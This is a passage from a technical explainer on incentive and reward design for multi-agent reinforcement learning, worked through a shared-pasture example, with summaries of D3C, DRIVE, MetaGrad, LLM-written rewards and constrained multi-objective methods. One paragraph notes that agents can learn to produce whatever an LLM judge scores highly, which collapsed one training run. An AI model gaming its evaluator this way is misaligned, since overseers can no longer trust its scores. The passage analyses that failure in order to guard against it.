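Suppose two agents have losses of 10 and 20. The first keeps 80% of its loss, the second keeps 70%, and each passes the rest to the other. Their mixed losses are 0.8 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 14 and 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 16, which add up to 30. Mixing never changes the total, because the shares of a loss that an agent keeps and passes on add up to 100%. At the start of training, every agent keeps 99% of its own loss.

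The agents then try to choose weights that make selfish behaviour less wasteful. They can't calculate the price of anarchy of the whole game, so D3C considers only the short line between their present joint policy and the one they will have after the next learning step. By applying the smoothness argument from an earlier section to that line, Gemp and colleagues proved that for small steps

1 ÷ local price of anarchy ≤ max { 1 + Δt × max[0, d(log fᵢᴬ)/dt + ‖∇fᵢᴬ‖² ÷ (μ fᵢᴬ)] }

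where the outer maximum is over the agents. Here Δt is the size of the step, ∇fᵢᴬ is the slope of agent i's mixed loss with respect to its own policy, and μ is a constant that the user chooses. The first term in the square brackets is large when the agent's mixed loss is rising quickly, and the second when the agent could still reduce that loss a lot by itself. In the experiments, a constant ε replaced the second term, and the logarithm was left out so that losses could be negative. The resulting rule is for each agent to keep its weights while its loss is falling and change them when it rises.

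The exact calculation requires each agent to know how its loss depends on everyone else's policy. For reinforcement learning, D3C uses trial and error instead:

1. The agent changes its weights slightly in a random direction.
2. It trains with the new weights for a random number of steps, between five and ten in most of the games.
3. It compares its average return with that of the previous trial.
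4. If the return fell, it moves its original weights in the opposite direction to the change it tried. If not, it leaves them alone.

The last step describes the rule when ε is zero. In three of the games, Gemp and colleagues set ε to 100, so the weights probably moved after nearly every trial and moved further after bad ones.

### Braess's paradox and other tests

The clearest test of D3C is a road network where adding a road makes everyone's journey longer, an effect called Braess's paradox. Four drivers travel from S to E, through either A or B. The times Gemp and colleagues report fit a network in which S–A and B–E each take 10 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers using that road, while A–E and S–B always take 45 minutes. Two drivers take each route, so every journey lasts 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

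If an instant link from A to B is added, the first driver to go S–A–B–E takes only 30 + 20 = 50 minutes, so switching saves time. The others also save time by switching, and eventually all four use the link. Each journey then takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returned to an old route would need 85, so nobody switches back. The price of anarchy is 65/80, or about 0.81.

Selfish learners settled at 80 minutes. With D3C, the average journey over 1,000 runs came close to the optimum of 65. D3C also shortened journeys on average in 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same paradox. These tests used the exact calculation, not the trial-and-error version. In the small example, a designer could close the link or charge a toll worth slightly more than the 15 minutes that the first driver saves. D3C is more useful when nobody knows in advance which road causes the problem.

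The exact-calculation version of D3C raised efficiency from 0.9 to almost 1 in a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The trial-and-error version came close to the cooperative optimum in a game where two agents collect coloured coins and picking up the other agent's colour hurts that agent, though the agents sometimes went back to taking each other's coins for a while. In a five-agent version of Clean Up, D3C raised both the total reward and individual rewards compared with selfish learning. Agents took turns cleaning, whereas with a team reward two agents always cleaned for the other three. In another apple-harvesting game, D3C improved on selfish agents only slowly.

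Because D3C evaluates only small steps, it can also stop at a poor local optimum. Gemp and colleagues give a two-agent example where this can happen even if the agents share their losses equally from the start. Agents trained on difference rewards can get stuck in the same way.

### When the scale of rewards changes

D3C adjusts its weights as it learns, but many schemes in which agents reward or penalise each other use fixed amounts. In MATE, for example, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, let R be the reward for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for a lone defector and S for the cooperator it exploits. MATE makes cooperation the best choice only if x is at least the larger of P − S and (T − R)/3. With T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, a token of 1 is enough. If all rewards are ten times larger, the dilemma is the same but the token must be worth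 at least 10.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) presents DRIVE, a scheme that avoids this by using differences between the agents' rewards. An agent whose latest result was at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the sender's reward. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has sent from its own reward.

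If one agent keeps exploiting another in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the defector sends 0 and the cooperator replies −3. The defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0, so they have swapped rewards. Altmann and colleagues proved that this swap makes cooperation dominant. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive factor, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the result. The proof assumes persistent exploitation. If the cooperator has averaged −1 so far, a single defection leaves the defector with −1, the same as it would get by cooperating.

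The researchers tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the coin game with two and four agents, and an apple-harvesting game with twelve. With unchanging rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the coin and harvesting games. The researchers then changed the size of the rewards during training in one of four ways. The rewards rose steadily to five times their original size, fell to about 2% of it, rose in steps from ten times it, or oscillated while shrinking. The first three changes barely affected DRIVE, and it recovered from brief drops in cooperation during the fourth. MATE held up in only one of the sixteen combinations of game and change, and sometimes did worse than agents without incentives. LIO coped in the four-agent coin game but cooperated much less in the other games.

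These results concern changes that affect every agent equally. The theory does not cover a sensor that wears out for only one agent, or rewards that the environment caps.

DRIVE's payments also need not balance. Suppose nineteen pasture agents graze four animals each, a greedy one always grazes six, and only the greedy agent sends its reward. It earns 5,820 and the others earn 3,880 each, so each replies −1,940. The greedy agent ends up with 3,880, less than the 4,000 it would get by grazing four, which is the intended effect. But the other nineteen each add 1,940 to their rewards, a total of 36,860, while the greedy agent gives up only 1,940. If real shepherds used this scheme, someone would have to pay the difference.

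The same rule also does not distinguish an exploited agent from an idle one. If one agent grazes nothing while the other nineteen each graze four animals and send their rewards, the idle agent's reward rises from 0 to 4,000, and its replies reduce each working agent's reward from 4,000 to 0.

### Private information and misreported rewards

The schemes so far mostly assume that everyone knows what the agents earn. When agents have private information, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem limits what any mechanism can achieve. Gemp and colleagues summarise it as showing that no mechanism can have all four of these properties: efficiency, budget balance, voluntary participation, and incentive compatibility, meaning that the behaviour the mechanism relies on is an equilibrium. The original 1983 theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an item is worth to them.

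Suppose a shepherd can sell a place on the pasture to another shepherd. The place is worth 300 to the seller and 500 to the buyer. If the buyer pays the value the seller reports, and the seller receives the value the buyer reports, neither can gain by lying. But the buyer pays 300 and the seller receives 500, so someone else must supply the remaining 200. A fixed price of 400 needs no subsidy, but it would prevent a worthwhile sale to a buyer who values the place at 380.

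The pasture charge with refunds has all four properties if the shepherds' alternative is for everyone to overgraze. It achieves a G of 80,000, the payments balance, each shepherd earns 4,000 instead of 2,400, and grazing four animals each is an equilibrium. This does not contradict the theorem, because the designer knows the gain per animal and can count the animals.

D3C guarantees only budget balance. Gemp and colleagues pursue efficiency by reducing the bound on the local price of anarchy. They start with nearly selfish agents to make participation attractive, and in their experiments agents usually earn more with D3C. Their proof that the outcome is an equilibrium of the game with mixed losses holds only under narrow conditions, one of which is that the agents' strategies are unconstrained.

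The incentive to lie depends on what the scheme measures. A shepherd charged 950 per animal saves 950 by hiding one, but the designer can check by counting the animals. Reward exchange requires the agents to know each other's incomes, which are harder to check. At the pasture's threshold of s = 0.061, hiding 1,000 of income saves a shepherd about 939. D3C has the same weakness, since every agent broadcasts its own reward and the method doesn't check it.

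Charging for harm also gives neighbours a reason to exaggerate their losses if the designer has to ask them how much they lost and then pays them the proceeds. VCG avoids this by not returning the payments to the agents. Gemp and colleagues object that the group then loses that money, so some of the original inefficiency remains.

DRIVE relies on a defector to report its own success. Altmann and colleagues calculate that a defector that sends nothing keeps its reward of T, while the agent it exploits stays at S. They argue that silence brings no lasting advantage because the defector gives up the benefits of the exchange. In their two-agent example, however, a silent defector gets 0 and a cooperator gets −1, so the dominance result depends on agents being unable to choose silence. They acknowledge that neither DRIVE nor any similar scheme based on agents' reports can punish an agent that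 always defects and never reports. False replies can also penalise an honest agent.

### Agents that opt out and newcomers

A charge keeps much of its effect even when some agents do not pay it. Suppose five of the twenty shepherds are exempt from a charge of 950 and graze six animals each. The other fifteen gain from adding animals only until the pasture is full, so they graze 50 between them. The total is still 80 animals, and G is still 80,000. But the exempt shepherds each earn 6,000, while the others average 3,333 before charges and refunds.

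A voluntary agreement to share income is less stable. Suppose twenty shepherds agree to maximise their combined income and divide it equally, and then one leaves and grazes six animals. The remaining nineteen do best by cutting their herds to 74 animals in total. They earn about 3,895 each, while the one who left earns 6,000. A second shepherd can also earn 6,000 by leaving. If the members readjust their herds each time someone leaves, shepherds keep gaining by leaving until only five members remain and the pasture has 118 animals.

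The shepherds could make an agreement that takes effect only if everyone signs. A shepherd who refused would then expect 2,400 instead of 4,000. But if one refused, the other nineteen would earn more by going ahead anyway, 3,895 instead of 2,400, so the threat to abandon the agreement works only if they can't change their minds. Willis and colleagues leave open how agents should enforce their commitments, but mention legal contracts and reputation as possibilities.

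Gemp and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If some players always defect and the rest use D3C, the D3C players end up with lower losses than the defectors. With ten players and one defector, their formulas give losses of about 8.1 for each D3C player and 9.9 for the defector. But in this game, unusually, each player benefits when the others attack each other, so cooperation among the rest harms the defector. In the pasture, an agent that does not join in benefits from the others' restraint, so the result does not carry over.

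In larger groups, DRIVE can tolerate some agents that do not reply, as long as every agent has at least one neighbour that replies honestly. A defector that reports its reward then still receives a penalty, and Altmann and colleagues show that this penalty does not shrink as the group grows.

Newcomers cause similar problems without breaking any promise. If a twenty-first shepherd arrives and grazes six animals outside the sharing agreement, the twenty members do best by cutting their combined herd to 74 animals, and each member's income falls from 4,000 to 3,700. A per-animal charge that also applies to the newcomer keeps the total at 80 without a new agreement, although the newcomer never consented to it. In D3C, existing agents can start passing their losses to a newcomer at once, with no step at which it could accept or refuse. Gemp and colleagues say the essential missing part of a market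 between agents is a negotiation phase in which agents could opt in or out of each exchange.

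## Letting an algorithm find or adjust the rewards

A designer can work out the pasture's charge by hand, but in a larger system an algorithm can search for it. An outer process sets some reward parameters, the agents learn from the resulting rewards, and the outer process scores their behaviour on G and tries new parameters. This gives a problem with two levels:

maximise G(π) over w, where π is a Nash equilibrium of the game with rewards Rᵢ + Θ(s, a; w)

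Θ is the payment or charge that the designer adds, and w is the list of numbers that determines it. In the pasture example, w could be a single number, the charge per animal. The table shows how the outer process would score different charges if the agents always reached equilibrium.

| Charge per animal | Animals at equilibrium | G |
|---|---|---|
| Below 325 | 120 | 48,000 |
| 500 | 108 | 62,640 |
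| 800 | 89 | 76,985 |
| 950 | 80 | 80,000 |
| Above 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

A search that starts at zero and makes small changes would find no improvement, because every charge below 325 leaves all the agents at six animals. If the search raises the charge too far, the agents go directly from the optimal number of animals to none, because an animal never earns more than 1,000.

### Black-box search with simulated agents

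One way to search is to ignore how the agents learn and record only which parameters led to which score. Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, did this with simulated agents:

1. The designer chooses values for w.
2. The simulated agents start with new policies and train until they converge.
3. The designer scores the result.
4. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and picks the values of w that it expects to improve most on the best one.

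The agents finish training before each change to the rewards, because learning is not generally guaranteed to converge if the rewards and the agents' policies change at the same time. Scoring each choice of rewards therefore takes a whole training run, so Mguni and colleagues chose Bayesian optimisation, which needs relatively few scores.

The method's first test used a Braess network, where selfish agents all crowded onto the middle link until the search found a toll that spread them out. The second used a simplified map of part of London with 8 junctions and 13 roads. After 150 outer rounds, the search had found three roads to toll, and total travel costs fell substantially. In the third test, 2,000 agents chose their locations, and the added rewards brought their distribution very close to a target map.

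In the road tests, the outer process scored how evenly traffic was spread over a chosen set of roads, rather than travel time. This worked on these networks, but an even spread is not generally the quickest arrangement when some roads are faster than others. An outer search optimises whatever score it receives, so a poor substitute for G misdirects it just as a poor local reward misdirects an agent.

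The theory covers only Markov potential games, the sequential version of the potential games described earlier. Mguni and colleagues state that adding Θ always preserves the potential, but this isn't true for every Θ. For example, if two agents have no rewards of their own and the designer rewards them according to the rules of rock–paper–scissors, the new game has no potential. In a single-step game, a charge that depends only on an agent's own action does preserve the potential.

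### Following the agents' next update

The outer process can save training runs if it knows how the agents learn. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how a small change in the incentive would alter each agent's next update, and how that update would alter the system objective. Their method, MetaGrad, repeats four steps:

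1. The agents act under the present incentive function, a neural network with parameters η.
2. Each agent updates its policy parameters from θᵢ to θ̂ᵢ, using rewards that include the incentives.
3. The updated agents act again, which shows the effect of what they have just learned.
4. The designer changes η in the direction that raises G.

Leaving out the cost of the incentives, step 4 uses the chain rule:

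dG/dη = Σ (dθ̂ᵢ/dη) × (dG/dθ̂ᵢ)

Suppose nineteen pasture agents graze four animals each, and a twentieth is equally likely to graze four or five. It grazes five with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only policy parameter. With a charge of c and a small learning rate α, its next update changes θ by 0.25α(925 − c), so each extra unit of charge lowers θ by 0.25α. Each unit increase in θ lowers the expected G by 0.25 × 215, or about 54. Raising the charge by one therefore raises the expected G by about 13α. This effect is present even at a charge of zero, where a small change in the charge doesn't change G in the equilibrium table, because the agent's probabilities shift before its final choice does.

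An ordinary reinforcement learner in the designer's place lacks this signal. As with gifts between agents, an incentive changes behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, so the designer's reward in that episode doesn't show whether the incentive worked. Yang and colleagues demonstrated the difference in a game called Escape Room. In one version, two of five agents must each lose 1 by pulling a lever so that the other three can leave and earn 10 each. A designer that gives the two lever-pullers just over 1 each gets a total of nearly 26 after subtracting these incentives. MetaGrad reached this optimum. With an ordinary learner as the designer, one of eight runs succeeded, and it used the same random seed that the researchers had used to tune the settings.

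They also tested MetaGrad on a small version of Clean Up, where it rewarded one agent for cleaning while another picked apples, and on a simulated economy in which agents of differing skill gathered materials, traded and built houses. In the economy, the designer set tax rates for seven income brackets, and its score was total output multiplied by a measure of equality. Without pretraining of the agents, MetaGrad scored higher than both an ordinary learner and the US federal tax schedule.

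In one run where the agents had first trained without taxes, MetaGrad found taxes by episode 1,300 that made incomes almost equal, and its score jumped. High earners then had little reason to work, and output fell to its lowest point near episode 8,900 before the tax rates adapted and it recovered. MetaGrad accounts only for the next update, so it captured the immediate gain in equality but not the loss of output, which took many updates to appear. In a real economy, people would have lived through the collapse before the tax rates adapted.

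Later work has given firmer guarantees for a narrower problem. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a leader that pays followers who do not affect one another, which rules out congestion. They proved that their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where no small change improves the result, but that result can still be poor. In their example, the leader gains 5 if one follower complies and 6 if both do, and persuading them costs 1 and 2. The best plan is to pay only the cheaper follower, for a net gain of 4. Paying nothing is also a stationary point, because a small payment costs money and changes no one's behaviour. In an experiment with two robots on a grid, three starting points led to final scores of 8.94, 1.75 and 0.07. The best run started from policies that already maximised the leader's value.

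### When each agent learns its own bonus

Both kinds of search need an outer process that can score the whole system. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, tried to do without one by giving each agent a small neural network that learned a bonus from that agent's observations. Three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. The baselines, both with a fixed, hand-made bonus, were IPPO, in which each agent learns independently, and MAPPO, in which a shared critic sees the whole state during training. Each method trained for 5,000 episodes with three random seeds.

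| Method | Average reward | Landmarks covered, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, fixed bonus | 1.92 | 0.27 |
| IPPO, fixed bonus | −23.19 | 0.96 |
| Independent agents, learned bonus | −24.20 | 0.89 |

Akella gives three reasons for the failure. Independent learners face a changing environment, an agent would have to consider exponentially many joint actions to judge its own contribution, and agents' own rewards conflict with the team's.

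The experiment shows only that this learned bonus did not help these agents on this task. The relevant comparison is with IPPO, and the difference of about one point was not statistically significant. MAPPO's large lead came with a different critic, not a better reward, so it is not evidence about learned bonuses. That lead is also hard to interpret. The task's own reward subtracts distances and collision penalties, so it can never be positive, and a score of 1.92 must include something else. MAPPO also covered the fewest landmarks, even though agents minimise their distances by standing on them. Akella writes that coverage was 7.5% better with the learned bonus than with IPPO, but the reported figures show it was 7.5% worse.

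The study also did not test two-level search, because its design had no step that scored the bonuses on G and corrected them. The barriers are real, but they do not rule out decentralised rewards in general. A charge per animal depends only on an agent's own herd, yet it stops overgrazing. The agents in D3C improved on selfish learning by adjusting their own reward mixes.

### Rewards written by language models

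A language model can serve as the outer designer by reading a description of the task and writing the reward as code. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) argues that this will make hand-made rewards obsolete. It argues that ordinary language expresses people's goals better than a weighted sum does, that a model can revise a reward when agents misbehave, and that people can read and check a written objective.

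Su and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from single agents. In a system called EUREKA, GPT-4 wrote rewards that beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Text2Reward achieved success rates above 94% on new movement tasks. CARD uses a language model to evaluate recorded behaviour, which avoids retraining an agent for every revision. Su and colleagues acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents are limited. They propose five experiments to fill the gap and predict favourable results, but ran none of the experiments.

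In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) run a direct test with two agents. In one kitchen from the game Overcooked, a counter separates two cooks, so one must pass ingredients to the other. The game's built-in reward includes 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, even one nobody ordered. Agents trained on this reward delivered 407 soups in 150 episodes, all of them invalid. Most contained one onion instead of three.

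Urgun and Gungor had GPT-6.1 Sol write replacement rewards under three conditions. In the first, it received summary statistics from earlier training runs, as in EUREKA. In the second, it could inspect the code and records and run short tests. In the third, it also received diagnostic measurements of the incentives. For the kitchens, the diagnostic replayed a recorded moment twice, once with a cook acting and once with the cook standing still, and checked which earned the higher reward. This resembles the one-action check described earlier for finding conflicts between L and G. The table gives the average task scores, excluding bonuses.

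| Source of the reward | Divided kitchen | Second kitchen | Foraging task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.66 |
| Model with summary statistics | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.74 |
| Model with tools | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.75 |
| Model with tools and diagnostics | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.88 |

The diagnostics helped most in the divided kitchen, where the model without them produced a worse reward than the hand-made one. The evidence is thin, with one search per condition and five training runs for each final reward. The 95% interval for the gain over the hand-made reward ran from −8.8 to 50.3. With twice as much training, the lead over the model with summary statistics shrank to about 5 points out of 168. Urgun and Gungor also designed the diagnostics separately for each task, so people still had to decide how to test the reward, even though they no longer wrote it.

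In their clearest result, the two cooks scored 65.6 when they shared the hand-made bonuses equally, but 0.4 when each bonus went only to the cook who performed the action. The cook who passed the ingredients earned nothing for doing so, and the team delivered almost no soup.

A reward that works in one setting may fail in the next. In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) had the same model develop a single reward program on three combat scenarios, then used it to train new agents on two scenarios the model had not seen, though Urgun had looked at one of them in pilot runs. The average win rate was 89.9%, compared with 51.0% for the built-in reward. Most of the gain came from one scenario, where the win rate rose from 27.3% to 96.1%. In the other, it rose from 74.6% to 83.6%, while a reward from a simpler EUREKA-style search did worse than the built-in reward, at 70.8%.

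In each of these tests, all the agents belonged to one designer and shared a goal. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model could design charges for agents whose owners want different things.

A written objective can also be as badly specified as a numerical one. Suppose the designer asks for a reward that makes agents "use the whole pasture and share it equally". Twenty agents with six animals each do exactly that, and G is 48,000. Su and colleagues also note that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, helping one another or just staying out of the way, and that different models may turn it into different code. This weakens their claim that written objectives are aligned with human intentions by default, because the agents learn from the code rather than from the sentence that people can easily read.

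Another risk of letting a model judge behaviour is that agents may learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. This may be why training collapsed when a second model scored the math-solving agents described earlier. Zhang argues that a judge's scores are only a proxy for an action's real effect until someone tests them by changing the action and observing the outcome. Urgun and Gungor avoided part of this risk by choosing the final reward on task score alone, although this doesn't protect against a mistaken G. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a coding agent searched for cooperative programs instead of rewards, and the kind of cooperation it found depended on which measure of welfare it had to maximise.

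### Training runs, simulators and moving targets

Every method here needs far more training than a single fixed reward does. If each of the 150 rounds in the London search took the 6,000 learning updates that Mguni and colleagues plot, the search took 900,000 updates in total. For each family of tasks, *GARDEN* allowed up to thirty training runs of about five million steps to develop one reward, and its combat search also made 155 calls to the language model. MetaGrad does not wait for the agents to converge, but it needs their policy parameters and gradients. If those are private, Yang and colleagues suggest imitating the agents with substitute models, which adds another source of error.

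Searches also usually run in a simulator, where small errors can have large effects. Suppose the simulator assumes that each animal gains 1,000 on an uncrowded pasture, and the search sets a charge of 950. If the real gain is 900, each animal would lose its owner 50, so nobody grazes any. Mguni and colleagues assume that the designer knows the agents' own goals or has a good approximation. That is reasonable for a company's own agents but much less so for twenty shepherds.

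A planner can instead learn from the real agents while it adjusts their incentives. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a planner that starts without knowing the agents' characteristics and estimates them from their responses. The planner can learn only where those responses vary smoothly with the incentive. In the pasture example, a planner that tried only charges below 325 would see six animals per agent every time and learn little about what charge would change that number.

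The agents keep learning while the planner adjusts the incentives, so the planner may be reacting to behaviour that is about to change. In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026), the planner changes incentives more slowly than the agents adapt. It does not need to know the agents' learning rule, but the method assumes that they settle down if the incentive stays fixed. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) divides time into seasons and updates the incentives between them, using noisy observations of what the agents did. It assumes that the agents play an equilibrium every season. The fast-learning drivers who switched between two identical roads every round would satisfy neither assumption, however long the planner waited between updates.

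## Weighing system metrics that compete

The methods so far treat G as a single number the designer already has, but few real systems come with one. A city wants its traffic signals to reduce delay, emissions and collisions. The operator of a computing cluster wants high throughput, a low peak load and a low electricity bill. The designer must first define each metric, including which parts of the system it covers and over what period. Peak load, for example, has to be a maximum over links or hours, because an average can hide one overloaded link. The designer must then combine the metrics into G or turn some into limits.

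Suppose the company that owns the pasture also wants birds to nest there, and is considering three plans.

| Plan | Animals per agent | Total gain | Nesting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 | 80,000 | 0 |
| Half | 2 | 40,000 | 4 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first animals disturb the birds most, so half the animals drive away more than half the pairs.

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other available outcome is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. All three plans are Pareto-optimal, but grazing six animals each is not, because it earns only 48,000 and leaves no more birds than the full plan. Pareto optimality rules out wasteful plans like that one, but the company still has to decide how much gain a pair of birds is worth to choose among the remaining plans.

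### Weighted sums and limits

The usual way to combine metrics is a weighted sum, G = Σ wₖmₖ, where mₖ is a metric and wₖ its weight. The weights determine how much of one metric makes up for a loss in another. If a nesting pair is worth v, the full plan is worth 80,000, the half plan 40,000 + 4v and the empty plan 10v. The half plan beats the full plan only if v is above 10,000 and beats the empty plan only if v is below about 6,667, so no value of v makes it the best of the three. At v = 8,000, the full and empty plans tie at 80,000, while the half plan is worth only 72,000. A designer who tried many weights would see the best plan switch from full to empty as v increased, and might wrongly conclude that no compromise existed.

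A limit on one metric does select the half plan. If at least three pairs must nest every year, the full plan breaks the limit, and the half plan earns more than the empty one.

Charges have the same weakness as weights here, because the pasture goes straight from full to empty when the charge per animal passes 1,000. A quota of two animals per agent does produce the half plan.

### Enforcing a limit with an adjustable penalty

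Learning agents respond only to rewards, so a designer usually builds the limit into G:

maximise gain + λ (pairs − 3)

The multiplier λ rises while the system breaks the limit and falls while the system is strictly within it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a general class of policies that can randomise, the penalised problem with the best multiplier has the same optimal value as the problem with the limit. *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) proves a similar result for teams whose members see only part of the system's state.

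These theorems concern limits on expected totals. In the pasture, the full plan is best for any λ below 8,000, and the empty plan is best for any λ above it. As λ adjusts, the pasture switches between the two plans, and in the long run it is full in seven years out of ten. The average gain is 56,000 and the average number of pairs is exactly three. This is better than the half plan's 40,000 if the limit applies to the average, but if it applies to every year, the system breaks it 70% of the time.

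Finding the right multiplier doesn't solve the problem either. At λ = 8,000, grazing the full plan every year scores as well as the mixture, even though no birds ever nest. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same difficulty for an agent that must cover two areas, where a policy that visits only one can maximise the penalised reward and still break the limits. The paper's method therefore begins by training a policy for all values of the multiplier instead of one.

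To enforce the limit every year, the designer can penalise each year's shortfall and give no credit for extra pairs:

gain − p × max(0, 3 − pairs)

The designer starts p at zero and raises it until no year falls short. Once p is above about 13,333, the full plan is worth less than 40,000 and the half plan becomes the best of the three. This works where the weighted sum failed because the value of a pair now depends on how many pairs there already are. A function that turns several metrics into one number is called a utility function, and this one is nonlinear.

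### Average results or each episode's result

A designer who uses a nonlinear utility function also has to decide when to apply it. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two criteria. Under scalarised expected returns, the designer averages each metric over many episodes and then applies the utility function to the averages. Under expected scalarised returns, the designer applies the function to each episode and then averages the results.

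Suppose a year is one episode, and its utility is the gain if at least three pairs nest and zero otherwise.

| Plan | Average gain | Average pairs | Utility of the averages | Average of yearly utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full every year | 80,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half every year | 40,000 | 4 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Empty every year | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Full in 7 years of 10, empty in 3 | 56,000 | 3 | 56,000 | 0 |

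The alternating plan is best by the first criterion and worthless by the second, because no single year has both gain and birds. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of commuters who choose between a taxi and a train. A commuter who has a monthly budget and needs to be on time at least 75% of the time should judge the averages, while one who can't be late on any day should judge each trip. With a weighted sum, the two criteria always give the same result, since the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

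Often the designer doesn't know the utility function when training starts, because prices may change or the people in charge can't state their preferences in advance. Rădulescu and colleagues recommend computing a coverage set, which contains at least one best policy for every utility function the users might have, and letting them choose from it later. For the pasture, a set that covers only weighted sums needs the full and empty plans. If the company might want birds every year, the set also needs the half plan. With many agents, the set can grow very large.

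### Reward shaping with two objectives

Agents still need individual rewards when G has several parts. *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2018) compared local rewards, team rewards, difference rewards and potential-based shaping on a problem small enough to list every Pareto-optimal outcome.

The agents are tourists on a beach with five sections in a row. Each starts on the second or fourth section, then either stays or moves once to a neighbouring section. The first metric, capacity, adds up x exp(−x/ψ) over the sections, where x is the number of tourists on a section and ψ is its ideal number. The second, mixture, is higher when sections have equal numbers of two types of tourist, although 70% of the tourists are of one type. Both metrics are highest when most tourists crowd onto one section, but the best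 number for each of the other sections is ψ tourists under capacity and one tourist of each type under mixture.

Mannion and colleagues rescaled both metrics to a range of 0 to 1 and weighted them equally. In each of fifty runs, they trained agents for 10,000 episodes and recorded the best trade-offs that appeared. They scored each set of trade-offs by its hypervolume, the area of all the metric values that at least one outcome in the set matches or beats. The table shows the average hypervolume as a share of the highest possible, and the number of Pareto-optimal outcomes found across all fifty runs.

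| Reward | 50 agents: hypervolume | 50 agents: optimal outcomes, of 12 | 100 agents: hypervolume | 100 agents: optimal outcomes, of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 99.7% | 12 | 99.3% | 16 |
| Team reward, hint to go to the middle | 92.2% | 10 | 85.2% | 0 |
| Team reward, hint to spread out | 73.5% | 1 | 58.8% | 0 |
| Team reward | 72.1% | 0 | 64.5% | 0 |
| Random moves | 69.5% | 0 | 48.1% | 0 |
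| Local reward | 60.0% | 0 | 57.9% | 0 |

The difference reward gave the best trade-offs in both versions, and its lead over the team reward grew with the number of agents. The hint to go to the middle helped a lot, as it did in the nine-pasture game.

Hypervolume counts the best episodes of a run, including lucky ones, so it doesn't measure what the agents settled on. For example, with 50 agents, three of the twelve optimal outcomes lie below a straight line between two others, as the half plan does, so no weighted sum makes them best. Agents trained on the difference reward still reached them, presumably while exploring or before they had finished learning.

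Difference rewards work with several metrics because the designer can subtract a separate counterfactual from each. Mannion and colleagues proved that an action that is Pareto-optimal under G is also Pareto-optimal under the difference reward. In an earlier paper, Mannion, Devlin and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping also leaves the Pareto-optimal outcomes unchanged.

When the utility is nonlinear, the designer should apply it to the whole system's metrics first and then subtract the utility the system would have without the agent. Subtracting the metrics first can give the worse action a higher reward. Suppose the utility is the lower of two metrics. One action by an agent gives the system values of 6 and 4, another gives 5 and 5, and without the agent the values would be 5 and 1. The second action is better for the system, with a utility of 5 instead of 4. If the designer subtracts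 first, the differences are 1 and 3 for the first action and 0 and 4 for the second. The lower differences are 1 and 0, so the agent prefers the first action. If the designer applies the utility first, the rewards are 4 − 1 = 3 and 5 − 1 = 4, so the agent prefers the second.

### Traffic signals under different weights

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of weights changes a traffic system. They trained signal controllers with four objectives in one simulator and tested them in a second that stood in for the real world. The efficiency objective weighted queues at 1, delay at 1 and waiting time at 0.5. The other three weighted queues at 0.5 and either CO₂, uneven service between approaches to a junction, or near-collisions at 2. The uneven-service objective also weighted waiting time at 1.

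The next table shows one hour of traffic on a network of seven signals modelled on Ingolstadt in Germany. The first row is the original controller, trained without access to these objectives. For each other row, the researchers trained a controller directly on that row's objective in the second simulator.

| Objective | Average travel time (s) | Vehicles served | CO₂ (kg) | Average queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
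| Original controller | 82.8 | 2,950 | 222.5 | 1.4 |
| Efficiency | 76.3 | 2,686 | 169.5 | 0.6 |
| Emissions | 76.7 | 2,698 | 171.2 | 0.6 |
| Even service | 90.6 | 2,581 | 185.1 | 1.0 |
| Safety | 283.2 | 1,302 | 205.1 | 3.6 |

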